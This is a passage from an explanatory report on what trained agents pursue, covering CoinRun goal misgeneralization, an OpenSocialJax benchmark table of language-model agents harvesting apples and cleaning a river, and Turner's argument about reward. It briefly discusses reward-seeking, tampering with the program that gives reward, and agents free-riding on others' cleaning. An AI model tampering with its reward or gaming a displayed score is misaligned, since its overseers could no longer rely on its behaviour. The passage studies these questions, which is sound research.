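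Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, using a few variables instead of the whole network. It predicted well even for kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to. So, at least for coloured shapes in small mazes, biases can be used to predict an agent's preferences, not just to describe them afterwards. Langosco and colleagues' result with a gem conflicts with the rule that "shape beats colour", which suggests that the rule won't hold for every set of objects or every network.

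### New partners and hidden rules

A new partner can also reveal differences in strategy that training did not. Suppose an agent trains on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner that always cooperates. If the agent ends up cooperating every round, it might be using grim trigger, which defects forever once the partner defects, or it might cooperate whatever happens. Both strategies produce the same play and the same rewards until a partner defects.

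Training with varied partners can separate such strategies, just as varying the coin's position separates "reach the coin" from "go right". The independent learners that Lanctot and colleagues studied may have done worse with new partners because they had trained with too little variety of partners. Varying the map as well would stop a pair from relying on one route or meeting place, but a pair that always trains together could still develop habits that a stranger wouldn't share.

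In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) test agents that must adapt to hidden rules and to other players at the same time. The agents are large language models, programs trained mainly on text, and they choose each move after reading a description of what they can see. Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps each on the same map with the same hidden rules. The agents carry notes and a record of their discoveries from one trial to the next, but their networks don't change.

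In OpenHarvest, agents eat apples of five colours. The reward for eating an apple depends on its colour and ripeness, and an eaten apple grows back only if others remain nearby. The rewards and regrowth speeds can combine in 60,466,176 ways. Guo and colleagues call all of these hidden rules, but in this report's terms the rewards are part of the reward function.

The table gives the results for teams of five copies of the same model, each tested on three sets of hidden rules.

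| Model | Payoffs known by the last trial | Apples eaten at their best-paying stage | Points per apple | Average return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 |
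| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 |

Knowing the payoffs didn't guarantee a high return. DeepSeek's agents knew as many of the payoffs as Claude's did, but ate more than half their apples too early. Dividing the returns by the points per apple suggests that each Claude agent ate about 16 apples per trial and each of the other models' agents about 14. Claude's lead over most models therefore came more from eating apples at the right time than from eating more of them. Claude's teams kept the orchard alive much longer than the other teams did, but every team eventually ate all the apples.

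The second game, OpenCleanup, rewards agents only for eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. The agents have to discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. Almost every model did better in the second trial than in the first, but agents in several teams then left more of the cleaning to others and earned less. Each agent saw only its own rewards, so it could easily credit a good trial to its own harvesting when the others' cleaning had made it possible.

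When five different models played together, Claude kept cleaning the river while two others almost stopped. The team did well, but Claude earned far less than when it played with copies of itself. In the orchard, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow once it saw the others eating them, and its advantage disappeared.

Guo and colleagues' payoff measurements help explain the contrast. They had copies of GPT-6-Luna play with instructions to care either about the group or only about themselves. In the orchard, selfish agents earned more than cooperators no matter how many of the others cooperated, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The river game was more like Chicken, because a lone cooperator earned more than a selfish agent in an entirely selfish group, where nobody cleaned and few apples grew. Each game had only three sets of hidden rules, so small differences between the models may not mean much.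 The results also show how these language models adapt, rather than what reward training in these games would produce.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

The CoinRun agents raise the more basic question of whether a trained agent pursues reward at all. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming its aim. In the policy-gradient rule, the return determines how much the parameters change, but the strategy doesn't take the return as an input. An agent rewarded for collecting coins might therefore learn to seek coins, go right, or follow habits that happened to work. It also has no experience that would lead it to sources of reward it has never tried, such as tampering with the program that gives the reward.

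The opposing case relies on thorough training. Each level that separates coins from the right-hand end corrects an agent that only goes right, and levels with worthless coins would correct one that goes for every coin. With enough variety, "it does whatever earns the most reward" may be the simplest accurate description of the agent. This is almost literally true of a Q-learner, which usually picks the action it estimates will earn the most reward. The description can also predict behaviour. A designer could work out from Pong's rules and rewards that the players should stop serving when scoring earned nothing, which is what happened.

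Turner's argument shows that an agent need not aim for reward, but it doesn't rule out that some agents do. If coins and reward always came together in training, the training supports "seek reward" as much as "seek coins". Describing an agent as a reward maximiser is reliable only where training was varied enough. From that description, we would wrongly expect the CoinRun agents to fetch a moved coin. They weren't maximising the critic's estimates of future reward either, since they ran straight past the wall where those estimates were highest.

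Moving the coin can't show whether an agent seeks coins or reward, because the agent still gets reward for reaching the coin. A designer could instead display a score during training that rises whenever the agent receives reward. After training, the corridor would have a coin at one end that doesn't raise the score and a lever at the other that does. An agent with memory could try both and then choose. Returning to the coin would suggest that it seeks coins, while returning to the lever would suggest that it seeks reward or the displayed score. Hiding the score in later tests could help show whether it seeks reward or the score. Agents can learn to pursue something on a display, as the ones that chased keys in their inventory display did.

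An agent whose behaviour depends only on what past rewards reinforced should adapt to new payoffs gradually, through further training, while one that pursues reward and understands that the payoffs have changed should switch immediately. In OpenHarvest, Claude Opus 5.5 ate most of its apples at the best-paying stage without any further training, so it could evidently use new information about rewards. But its instructions were to maximise its score, so this is evidence that a language model can pursue a reward when asked to. It doesn't establish whether training on rewards would make an agent do so unasked.
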